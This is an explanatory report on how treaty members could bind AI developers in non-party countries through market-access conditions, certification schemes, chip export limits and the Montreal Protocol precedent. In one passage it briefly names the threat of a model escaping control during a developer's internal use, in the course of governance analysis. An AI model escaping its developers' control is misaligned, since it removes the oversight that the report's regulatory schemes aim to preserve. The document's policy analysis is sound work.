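# How an AI regulator can bind firms in countries outside its treaty by setting conditions on market access

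## What does it mean to bind a firm whose country has not joined the treaty?

An international AI regulator, created by treaty, would set safety standards for advanced AI models and check whether developers meet them. No such body exists as of December 2026. Its founding treaty, like any treaty, would bind only the states that joined it. The companies that build the strongest models work from a few countries, above all the United States and China, and the governments of those countries may choose not to join.

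A state that has consented to a treaty, usually by ratifying it, is a party to it, and any other state is a non-party. Parties still control access to their own customers, so they can forbid the sale of any model that falls short of the treaty's standards, wherever its developer is headquartered. This is called market-access conditionality, which means allowing a product or service to be sold in a territory only if its maker, or its maker's country, meets stated conditions. Governments have long applied such rules to cars, medicines and food, and the European Union now applies them to AI.

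Suppose a developer has all its offices, staff and computers in a non-party country and makes three AI models. It keeps the first on its own servers and sells access through an online interface, so customers abroad can send requests and get answers back (the hosted model). It publishes the weights of the second, which are the numbers fixed by training, so anyone can download and run it (the open-weight model). It exports the third inside machines such as surgical robots (the embedded model). The states that have joined the treaty want all three to meet its standards.

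### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties are agreements between states, and they normally bind companies only through national law. If the developer's home country joined, its government would sign the treaty and then ratify it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the main rules on treaties, defines ratification as the act by which a state establishes its consent to be bound. Parliament would pass a statute turning the treaty's standards into duties for developers, though in some countries a ratified treaty has effect in the courts without one. A national agency would then license, inspect and fine the developer under that statute. If the agency did nothing, the other parties could accuse the government of breaching the treaty, but they would have no claim against the developer.

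The EU has followed this pattern with the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject. Under the proposed decision to join, which EU Monitor reproduces, the Union would implement the convention "exclusively" through its AI Act and other EU law. A company that failed to comply would answer to regulators under the AI Act and could not be charged with breaching the convention.

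If a firm's home state has not joined a treaty, the treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for that state "without its consent", under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980). Article 35 sets a stricter test for obligations. The parties must intend the provision to create the obligation, and the non-party state must expressly accept it in writing, so neither silence nor years of friendly cooperation would be enough. The 1986 Vienna Convention extends the principle to treaties that involve international organisations. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), a commentary on the parallel article, calls the rule a fundamental principle of international law and reports that the drafters hardly disputed the principle and argued mostly about its consequences and exceptions.

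One exception is that a treaty rule can come to bind countries outside the treaty as customary law, once states generally follow it and believe the law requires them to. Standards for testing AI models are far from meeting that condition.

### What a state may do about a foreign company

A state with no authority over a developer's government may still have some authority over the developer. International lawyers call this authority jurisdiction and divide it into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules for persons or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to subject someone to the state's courts. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel or punish, such as by searching an office, seizing goods or collecting a fine.

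These powers do not reach equally far. A state may normally enforce only on its own territory, unless another state lets it in. It may prescribe more widely. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an American summary of the law with no binding force of its own, gives the usual grounds:

- **Territory:** conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part within the state, and persons or things present there.
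- **Effects:** conduct elsewhere that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect within the state.
- **Nationality:** what the state's own nationals do, at home or abroad.
- **Security:** certain conduct by foreigners abroad that is directed against the security of the state or a few similar interests.

The Restatement (Fourth), the successor to that work, also recognises territory and effects as grounds for jurisdiction. H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page from an open legal casebook, reprints the section on effects, which refers to conduct that "has" a substantial effect and omits the older wording about intended effects. The omission could matter for AI rules, since much of their purpose is to prevent harm before it happens.

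Rules that reach abroad were once rare. *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), a paper from the yearbook of the United Nations' International Law Commission, says they have become increasingly common, largely because more people cross borders and more corporations operate in several countries.

The treaty's members cannot base jurisdiction over the developer on nationality, because the company is foreign. The embedded model is the simplest case, since the robot is in a hospital on a member's territory. The hosted model runs abroad, but the customer receives its answers in a member state, so territory and effects both provide some basis for jurisdiction. The open-weight model is harder. The developer posts the file entirely from its home country and may never deal with anyone in a member state, so members would have to rely on effects to regulate the posting. They would still have full authority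 over anyone who runs the downloaded model inside their borders.

Writing a rule for foreign firms is easier than enforcing it. A member state could pass a statute against training a dangerous model anywhere in the world, and might even defend it by pointing to the model's effects within its borders. But its inspectors could not enter the developer's building, and its courts could not send anyone to collect the fine.

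### Putting a condition on entry

Market-access conditionality gets around this gap by making compliance a condition of market access, which a state can withhold at home. The parties agree on a standard, and each writes it into its own law, so that nobody may sell or import a model without proof that it meets the standard. The developer can then submit its model for testing and sell it in those countries, or keep it out of them. If it sells without approval, the authorities act inside their own borders. Customs officers hold the robots at the port. A regulator orders local companies to stop reselling the hosted model, and a hospital that buys it anyway breaks its own country's law.

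In such an arrangement, the treaty coordinates the conditions that states set on access to their markets. Each state has authority over its own market and could impose the same condition alone, as the EU does. When states act together, they form a larger combined market, and a developer that refuses the standard loses access to all of it instead of to one state's market. The proposed International AI Organization would rely on pooling markets in this way.

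The two routes compare as follows.

| | Treaty jurisdiction | Market-access conditionality |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Consent of the developer's home state | Each member state's authority over its own territory |
| Whom it binds | The home state and, through its law, every developer there | Developers that sell in member markets, and the importers, resellers and users located in them |
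| Conduct covered | Whatever the treaty names, including the training and internal use of models that never go on sale | Sale and use in member markets, plus any conduct abroad that members make a term of sale |
| Inspection | The home state can admit foreign inspectors and compel the developer to open its doors | Only if the developer agrees and its government does not forbid it |
| Sanctions | Penalties under the home state's law; claims by other parties against a state that fails to act | Exclusion from member markets; fines on whatever assets lie within members' reach |
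| Exit | The state withdraws from the treaty, or the developer moves abroad | The developer stops selling |

For AI safety, the most serious difference is probably in the conduct covered. Some of the worst outcomes people fear could happen before any sale. A thief could steal the weights during training, or a model could escape control while the company is using it for its own research. A home state that had joined a treaty could regulate all of that. Members of a market scheme could try to do the same by making it a condition of sale that the developer open every training run to inspection, including runs for models it will never offer them. But the condition has force only as long as the developer wants the sales, so a company that relies on contracts from its own government, or keeps its best model for internal use, can ignore it.

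Exit also differs, because leaving a market is a business decision, while leaving a treaty is a public act of government. The developer could withdraw the hosted model overnight by refusing customers from member countries, and it could withdraw the embedded model by no longer shipping to them. Conditions on market access are weakest for the open-weight model. The developer can't withdraw it in the same way, because copies stay on other people's computers even if it takes the file down. Exclusion also wouldn't hurt the developer much, since it earned nothing from the downloads. It may earn something from related services, however, and members could threaten those.

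### In what sense the condition binds

Conditions on market access bind a foreign developer in one sense, even though it can leave the market. While the developer sells its hosted model in a member state, the duties that come with the sale are ordinary law there, and it must fulfil them to keep its customers there. Similarly, a foreign bank is free never to open a branch in Norway, but if it opens one, it must follow Norwegian banking law there.

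In other respects, "bind" is too strong a word. The developer's home state has no duty to change its laws, admit inspectors or restrain its developers. Once a developer leaves the market, its duties no longer apply to future business. Some versions of the scheme put no duty on the developer at all. For example, if a member state forbids its hospitals to use uncertified models, the law binds the hospitals, and the developer only loses some buyers.

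The developer has a legal duty only if it sells in member markets. The commercial pressure to keep selling there varies a great deal between companies, depending on how much revenue they would lose by leaving. A company that earns half its revenue in those markets has no practical option to leave, while one that earns two percent there could leave with little loss.

A non-party government could object that these conditions impose a treaty obligation on it indirectly, since its companies end up following rules that it refused to accept. This objection has some political force, but it looks weak as a reading of Article 34. The article concerns obligations, and the non-party still has none, because the members have only decided what may enter their own territory. The objection is stronger where members shut out every company from a country until its government changes its laws, because the pressure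 then falls on the state itself. Even then, the state is being pressed to consent, which is different from being bound without its consent. Whether trade law and the law of jurisdiction allow such conditions is a separate question.

### What governments have agreed so far

By the end of 2026, governments had progressed as far as two political statements and one treaty. None of them makes market access depend on an international AI standard.

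On 21 September 2026 the President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, signed by leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. The signatories called on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They came closest to proposing a regulator when they asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would write standards, make it possible to check whether developers meet them, and bring governments together once models reached certain levels of capability. The signatories represent considerable markets, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. But the call asks states only to explore creating the institution,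 and it has no provision for companies whose governments stay out. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing.

Britain, France and Japan were among the nine countries that, along with nine companies, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* on 9 November 2026 (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accountability for everyone involved in AI, and shared systems for reporting incidents and giving early warning. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". A condition on sales has trouble reaching training and internal use. The declaration acknowledges the danger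 that users will remove safeguards from open-weight models and the importance of addressing it, but does not commit anyone to a particular remedy.

The declaration is unusual for the companies that signed it. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed although the United States did not, so a company can make international commitments even when its government does not. But these commitments are only promises, because the declaration is a diplomatic statement with no penalties and no consequences for market access. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign.

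The treaty is a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States signed that day. According to the Council of Europe (2026), Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in late October the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed no other ratification.

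The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. A waiting period follows, so even a fifth ratification in December 2026 would bring the convention into force only on 1 April 2027. Until it is in force, the convention has no parties in the Vienna Convention's strict sense, because a party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. The United States has signed but not ratified, so it would remain a third state even after that date. China took no part in the drafting and cannot join before the convention is in force. After that, it would need an invitation, which requires the parties' unanimous consent.

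The convention's duties fall on "each Party", and those concerning private companies are loose. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, while Ukraine chose other measures. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), this duty does not necessarily require legislation, and voluntary measures can count. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

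Enforcement is also weak. Parties report to a conference of the parties within two years and periodically after that, and each sets up its own domestic oversight. They settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and there are no international inspectors. Lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird, quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*, found "no strict enforcement criteria" and expected that this could limit the convention's impact. According to the explanatory report, the convention does not expressly regulate the market aspects of AI. Parties may give wider protection than it requires, and a party could add conditions on market access under its own law.

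Suppose the developer's home country is the United States, and the United States ratifies. The developer might still face no new legal duty, because Washington could meet its duty towards private companies with voluntary measures, and the training of unreleased models would mostly fall outside the convention anyway. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, already covers a developer that sells in the EU, whether or not its home country has ratified the convention. On ratifying, the EU declared that it would apply the convention, through the AI Act, to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union, so coverage depends on where the product goes. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought the EU had signed the convention in an attempt to "internationalise the AI Act", Computer Weekly reported.

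## How would an international AI regulator use its members' markets?

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would approve countries rather than companies. Approved countries would refuse AI products from unapproved ones. The plan covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services, because Trager and colleagues expected arms control to take much longer and private companies were already building most of the leading models.

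### How country certification would work

The plan has six steps:

1. A group of states founds the IAIO and agrees on minimum standards for AI developers, data centres and national regulators.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law and gives a national agency the power to license and inspect developers.
3. The IAIO audits the state. It checks that the law meets the standards and that the agency can reliably enforce it.
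4. If the state passes, the IAIO certifies it, and the state keeps its certificate only while it continues to comply.
5. Certified states ban imports that rely on AI from uncertified states.
6. Certified states may also stop selling AI chips and other inputs to uncertified ones. A certificate would not guarantee such sales, since governments restrict chip exports for other reasons too.

Trager and colleagues took this pattern from the international bodies for aviation, shipping and money laundering.

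The IAIO could not ban anything. Its certificates would matter only because national laws referred to them, so the authors think the IAIO could work without special treaty powers, perhaps even as a private non-profit. Joining would not be enough to secure market access. If a state joined but failed to police its developers, the other members would treat its products like those of a non-member.

Under the plan, the IAIO audits countries mainly to protect AI companies' secrets. To test an advanced model properly, an inspector may need to see its internal workings and how the developer trained it. Governments with leading AI companies would worry that international inspectors might pass this knowledge to rivals. National agencies therefore inspect the companies, and the IAIO inspects the agencies. Small countries that could not afford an agency could ask the IAIO to inspect their companies,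 though the home government would still impose any penalties.

Trager and colleagues word the import ban in several ways, and the wording determines how much trade it would stop. In one passage it covers "relevant AI products". Elsewhere it covers any goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, or any product developed with AI trained there. The narrow wording would cover the embedded model and the hosted model. The broad wording would also make a car illegal in member markets if its engineers had used the hosted model to write the braking software. Engineers now use AI so widely that this could affect a large share of manufactured goods.

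The broad wording would put far more pressure on an uncertified country. It would also give some leverage over the open-weight model, because manufacturers that built products with the downloaded file would lose their sales in member markets. But it would be very hard to enforce, since nothing in a finished car shows which model helped design it. The paper describes how the forestry industry traces certified wood through every company that handles it, and notes that techniques exist for marking digital files. Even so, members would depend on manufacturers to keep honest records of the models they used.

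### What the licensing thresholds would catch

Trager and colleagues sketch an example of a standard, a licensing system that every certified country would have to run. Developers would need a licence for any model trained with more than 10^24 computing operations. Before training, they would tell the national agency about their methods, data and hardware, and they or outside testers would assess the risks. Developers would also need a licence for themselves, which would depend on their security and past compliance.

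Data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence too. Their operators would have to account for every chip they bought, refuse to serve unlicensed developers, and report any customer training a frontier model.

These numbers were illustrations from 2023 that the authors expected regulators to adjust, and by 2025 they already looked low. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 operations by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, at about 4 × 10^24. The leading models of late 2026 are very probably far above the threshold.

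Better algorithms have also made models trained at the threshold more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. If that trend has held, a developer in 2026 could use 10^24 operations to train a model that would have needed about 27 times as many in 2023. A fixed threshold would therefore cover more and more models, and the models just below it would become more capable.

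The data-centre threshold also leaves a gap. A developer could train a model that requires a licence in a data centre that does not, and the operator would have no duty to report it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a widely used AI chip, could perform 10^24 operations in two years. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would need only about twelve days. A site that size is tiny compared with the largest data centres, which by 2025 had the computing power of more than 100,000 H100s. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators might do better to measure a site's total computing speed than to count its chips.

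### Why members would have to enforce the bans

Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them. Suppose hospitals in a certified country use a cheap diagnostic system from an uncertified one. Banning it would cost the hospitals $100 million a year, while the pressure on the uncertified government would benefit every member, so each member would rather leave the ban to the others. This free-rider problem often weakens the enforcement of international agreements.

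Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, after a period of notice. A country that went on importing the diagnostic system would lose its own certificate. If its companies sold $2 billion of AI products to other members, it would risk those sales to save $100 million. Each government would have a selfish reason to enforce the ban, and they could avoid enforcing it only by acting together. The report treats this rule as optional. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, includes the import ban among the standards for certification and adds the chip ban as a possibility.

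The rule does not remove the free-rider problem completely, because someone still has to take the certificate away. That would be easy with a small country, but if the country bought a third of everyone's exports, the other members would suffer from the decision and would be tempted to overlook the breach. Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers' different interests in AI make the IAIO hard to govern. One of their suggestions is to give the most advanced AI states more say on its board, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for advanced nuclear states. This might persuade those states to join, but it would also give them more influence over their own certification.

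Compulsory enforcement also makes the system more fragile. Suppose members together buy $100 billion of AI products a year, and the largest member, which buys $40 billion of that, leaves. The others must ban its AI. A smaller member that runs its hospitals and tax offices on that country's models has to choose between keeping them and selling to the remaining markets, worth $60 billion. If it keeps the models and leaves, the member markets shrink again, and the next country has less reason to stay.

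Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few key markets could start such a cascade. The system might then fall back to voluntary enforcement or collapse. If enforcement were voluntary from the start, each member could decide for itself whether to keep trading with a country that left. Compulsory bans would also take more political will to launch than voluntary ones.

### A careful company in an uncertified country

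Country certification offers nothing to a company that is safer than its government requires. Suppose our developer's home country has no certificate. Even if the developer reports its training runs, pays outside experts to test its models and protects its weights as well as any company in the world, members ban its products. The developer cannot ask the IAIO for an inspection, because the IAIO inspects companies only when their government requests it. A less careful competitor can sell freely if its country is certified, which depends on whether the national agency passes the audit.

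This gives the developer little incentive to spend more on safety, since doing so would not win it any customers in member markets. It could lobby its government to seek certification, which is partly what the threat of exclusion is meant to encourage. Trager and colleagues point out that companies under strict rules often want foreign competitors to face the same rules, and that this may have helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. But those companies were asking for rules on others, while a developer in an uncertified country would have to ask for stricter rules on itself and every local competitor.

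Alternatively, if the ban depends on where a model was trained, the developer could move and train its next model in a certified country, where the agency would regulate it. Members would probably welcome that. But a small company may not be able to afford the move, and the developer's existing models would stay banned.

A larger difficulty arises if the United States or China stays out. Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI states have begun to regulate at home and will help to build the system. Under that assumption, the uncertified countries would mostly be ones that wanted access to the leaders' technology. If the leaders were uncertified, members would be denying their own hospitals and companies some of the best models. They would also have less control over AI chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. Members might still control other parts of the supply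 chain, such as the machines that print the most advanced chips, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

### Certifying companies or models instead

Members could avoid punishing careful companies outside the treaty by judging each company separately from its government. Under firm certification, the regulator would approve a developer after checking its security, testing and track record. It could also approve individual models, much as medicines agencies approve drugs.

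| | Country certification | Firm certification | Approval of single models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator checks | National law and the agency that enforces it | The developer's practices across all its models | One version of one model |
| Pressure on the home government | Strong, because every AI exporter in the country depends on the certificate | Weak, because companies can qualify without any change in the law | Very weak, because a developer can qualify one product and change nothing else |
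| Cost to the regulator | Periodic audits, with national agencies doing the daily work | Continuous inspection of every developer, often abroad | Testing of every new model and major update |
| Fairness to the firm | Poor, because its access depends on its government | Good, because its access depends on its own conduct | Good for the product tested, but costly for firms with many models |

Treating companies more fairly reduces the pressure on their government. The most influential companies in an uncertified country are likely to be its largest exporters, which can also most easily afford firm certification. Once certified, they would have little reason to lobby for a change in the law. Smaller developers would remain outside the system, and developers that never sold abroad would remain unregulated.

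Firm certification may be more practical in AI than in most industries, because only a few companies can train frontier models. The 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations also appeared over several years, so testing each one would be possible. Keeping the approvals up to date would be harder. Trager and colleagues note that people can transform what a model can do by building new systems on top of it, so a regulator might need to test a model again within months of approving it.

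The choice also affects how well the regulator can reach models that never go on sale. Approving individual models misses them, and firm certification covers them only if the developer agrees. Country certification probably protects best against accidents during training if the developer's home country joins, because its government can compel access. If the country refuses to join, firm certification is likely to achieve more, at least with developers that want to sell in members' markets.

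Members might want to monitor individual foreign companies as well as certify their governments. Trager and colleagues consider letting the IAIO or a leading state do this monitoring, and making trade conditional on the companies' governments accepting it. They warn that other countries would see this as states applying their laws outside their own territory, and that it would probably be controversial. It could also make certification less attractive, because a government that had paid for an agency and passed its audit would get less in return if its companies still had to admit foreign inspectors.

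Members could limit firm certification to companies in uncertified countries, so that certified countries would keep this advantage. But uncertified governments would then have less need to join, since their best companies could already sell. Temporary firm certificates might help, because a careful developer could keep selling for a few years while its government knew that the arrangement would end.

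### Private regulators with licences from several states

An international body need not do the inspecting itself. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Hadfield is an academic, and Clark works at Anthropic, which such regulators would oversee.

In this model, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve that outcome, and they can use written rules, automatic monitoring or anything else that works. They compete for clients on cost and efficiency. In theory they cannot compete by being lenient, because the government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator that fails to achieve the outcome.

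Hadfield and Clark apply this to the danger of someone using a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would set a date by which every developer, including those that publish their models' weights, must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts would license only testers whose work justified high confidence that a model could withstand the strongest known attempts to misuse it. The panel would revise its requirements as it learned more.

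A private regulator could hold licences from many governments at once. The governments could agree on common licensing requirements, or accept tests a regulator had done under another country's licence. Hadfield and Clark expect this to be easier than getting diverse countries to agree on one detailed set of rules, because a government that wanted something different could still ask for it, perhaps at a higher price.

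A developer in a non-party country could get a form of firm certification by hiring a private regulator that the members had licensed. If it passed the regulator's tests, it could sell in members' markets, whatever its own government thought of the treaty. That government might also object less to a private contractor than to foreign officials. But the regulator would have less power there than in a member country. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a private regulator gets its authority from both a contract with the company and government permission to impose fines or requirements. The non-party government would not have given that permission, so the regulator would have only the contract. If the developer refused to cooperate, the regulator could withdraw its approval, and members could then exclude the developer from their markets.

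The small number of frontier developers is a more serious problem here than for a public inspector. This approach needs enough business to support several competing regulators, and companies must be able to switch between them easily. With only a handful of possible clients, a regulator that lost one might lose much of its income, so it would have a strong reason to keep that client happy. Mutual recognition could make this worse, because a developer could choose a regulator licensed by the least demanding member. Member governments would need enough expertise of their own to notice if regulators were too lenient.

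### Withholding chips from non-parties

Members can also put pressure on non-parties by refusing to sell to them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, relies mainly on this method. It is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until doing so is safe. The draft bans new training above 10^24 operations, with a few possible exceptions. Trager and colleagues would start to require a licence at the same level.

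Article I allows only parties to own or operate AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. Under Article VI, parties can normally buy chips from one another, while a technical body tracks every sale. Sales to non-parties, or to companies based in their countries, face a "presumption of denial". The drafters describe this as permitting sales to parties only, although a presumption leaves some room for exceptions. The same presumption applies to the machines that make AI chips. Even parties need special approval for these, because a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

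Non-parties could still rent chips in a party's data centre over the internet, as long as the technical body could monitor their use. In notes on the draft's website, If Anyone Builds It suggests that parties could go further and stop non-parties from renting chips or using AI models online.

The draft has no standing ban on AI products from non-parties, so our developer could keep selling its hosted model in member markets. The drafters note, however, that AI chips typically last only a few years, and the developer would struggle to replace its chips unless its country could make them. This pressure would grow slowly, and it would also affect a company with no foreign customers. But a careful developer would be no better off than under the IAIO, because the draft gives a company no way to qualify without its government.

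The chip restrictions are the mildest part of a system that ultimately relies on force. If there were credible evidence that a non-party was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would allow the parties to use cyberattacks and military strikes on its hardware as a last resort, normally after sanctions and other measures had failed.

The system depends on the United States and China, which would lead it. Scher and colleagues consider both essential to any agreement and admit that the political will does not yet exist. The two countries would be the first members of the governing council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version from If Anyone Builds It, has almost identical terms for non-parties but creates a 15-member council that decides most matters by majority. An exceptional sale of chips to a non-party would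 be easier to approve under that version, because neither country could block it alone.

The draft also tries to prevent the kind of cascade that threatens the IAIO. Under Article XV, a country that wants to leave must give a year's notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025), so that it cannot leave with the technology it acquired as a member. But the country might refuse to give up the hardware, and the other parties would have to decide whether to take it by force. The drafters acknowledge this difficulty and mention North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

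## Which treaties already restrict trade with non-parties, and did it work?

Treaties on wildlife, chemical weapons and other subjects have restricted trade with countries outside them for decades. The closest precedent for an AI regulator is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Its parties may not trade in those chemicals with non-parties, and by 2009 every country had joined. Scholars disagree about how much the trade bans contributed to countries' decisions to join.

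### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

The Montreal Protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronic circuits. CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released, so a country outside the protocol could have undone the parties' cuts and made money by taking over the business they were giving up. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how the parties tried to prevent this with three stages of trade restrictions.

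The first stage covered the chemicals themselves. Parties had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. The second stage covered products that contained the chemicals. The parties listed six kinds, including car air conditioners, refrigerators and fire extinguishers, and had until May 1993 to ban imports of them from non-parties. The third stage would have covered goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, from electronics to frozen food.

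The protocol also gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. It limits each party's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract what it exported to non-parties. If it made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-party, its consumption would count as 100 tonnes instead of 80. Amendments replaced this penalty with a ban on exports to non-parties.

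Parties to the Montreal Protocol can add new chemicals by amendment, and each country decides whether to ratify. A party that has not ratified an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals added by that amendment. In 1997 the protocol had 163 parties, but only 72 had ratified the 1992 amendment, so the other 91 could face trade bans on only some chemicals. An AI regulator would need a similar rule to keep raising its standards as models improved. Otherwise, a country could join once, reject every later standard and keep its full access to members' markets.

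### How a non-party could keep trading

Paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Article 4*, allows trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties decides that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data showing this. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* includes a 1992 decision on applying this exemption to Colombia. A government that phased out its CFCs could therefore keep its trade without ratifying.

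A company in a non-party country could also keep exporting by changing its products, even if its government did nothing. The product ban covered only goods containing the chemicals, so a refrigerator maker could switch to another coolant. The International AI Organization proposed by Trager and colleagues would give such a company no equivalent option.

The parties never put the third stage into effect. In 1993 their technical panel studied whether customs officers could identify goods made with CFCs. A laboratory could find traces in some goods, but only at great expense, and electronics cleaned with CFCs had no traces left to detect. The panel concluded that the cost of testing so many products would greatly outweigh the benefit to the ozone layer, and the parties dropped the plan. An import ban on all goods designed with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty.

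### Did the trade bans bring countries in?

Membership of the Montreal Protocol grew. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, 46 countries ratified it at first, including the United States, France, Germany and Japan. By 1997 only 24 countries remained outside. They had about 120 million people between them and did not produce or use significant amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals.

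The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade bans much of the credit in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). He argues that a treaty on a shared problem has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and still require a substantial change in behaviour. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases did none of these. The United States stayed out, and in 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30 percent above its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 percent, but it could escape this penalty by negotiating a generous target for that period.

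Threats of trade sanctions are often hard to believe, because severe sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett thinks the Montreal threat was credible because the parties would have gained from carrying it out. If they had kept buying CFC products from non-parties, production would have moved there, and the parties' own companies would have lost business without any benefit to the ozone layer.

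The import ban on the chemicals took legal effect in 1990, but so many countries joined the treaty that the bans soon had little trade left to stop. Barrett writes that the parties never had to impose the restrictions because the threat was enough, though this is not literally true of the chemicals.

South Korea is the best evidence for Barrett's argument. It made 36 percent of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient in them. It also expected the switch away from CFCs to cost much more than it would receive in aid. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol threatened its sales in the United States and Europe. It joined in 1992. The OECD lists other reasons Korea had to join, including public concern, technical help with substitutes, and a ten-year grace period for developing countries.

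A circuit board cleaned with CFCs contains none afterwards, so much of the threat to Korean electronics came from the third stage, which the parties abandoned a year after Korea joined. Korea had responded to a threat that nobody had shown to be practical. An AI regulator that threatened to ban everything designed with uncertified AI would probably have less success, because exporters could see in advance how hard the ban would be to enforce.

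The trade bans had much less effect on India and China, which together had almost 40 percent of the world's population. The bans had been in the protocol since 1987, but apart from Mexico very few developing countries joined before 1990. India and China said they would join only with enough financial help. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries the extra cost of complying. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and the parties added $80 million to cover India and China. By 2009 rich countries had contributed more than $2.5 billion, according to Barrett's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009).

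According to the OECD, the fund and the bans worked together. The fund brought in India and China, which left the remaining non-parties with few countries to trade with, and the bans then gave almost all of them a reason to join. This explanation is plausible, but the OECD also says that nobody can separate the effects of the two policies. The parties applied both to the whole world at about the same time, so no group of countries faced the bans without the fund after 1990.

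### Cheap substitutes

CFCs also proved easier to replace than almost anyone had expected. In 1987 American companies sold more than $500 million worth of them a year, and over $128 billion of equipment in the country relied on them. Although industry argued that no acceptable alternatives existed, DuPont, the largest American producer, had already announced in October 1986 that it could have substitutes on the market within five years given the right incentives. Some companies saved money by replacing CFCs. Texas Instruments, for example, redesigned how it made electronics and cut its cleaning costs by more than $300,000 a year.

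The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the protocol gave them a new market when it closed the old one. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, argues that this commercial opportunity explains much of the protocol's success and calls it a "best-case scenario" for the producers. Gareau contrasts CFCs with methyl bromide, a pesticide that the parties took much longer to phase out. In 1997 the protocol's technical panel found no significant technical or economic obstacle to stricter controls, but after a fierce debate the parties gave developed countries until 2005, with exemptions for critical uses, and developing countries until 2015.

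The parties also agreed to ban trade in methyl bromide with non-parties, so the comparison shows a limit of trade bans. They can push a country to join a treaty, but its members still decide how strict it is. Barrett warns that stronger penalties may even lead countries to negotiate weaker rules to avoid the penalties.

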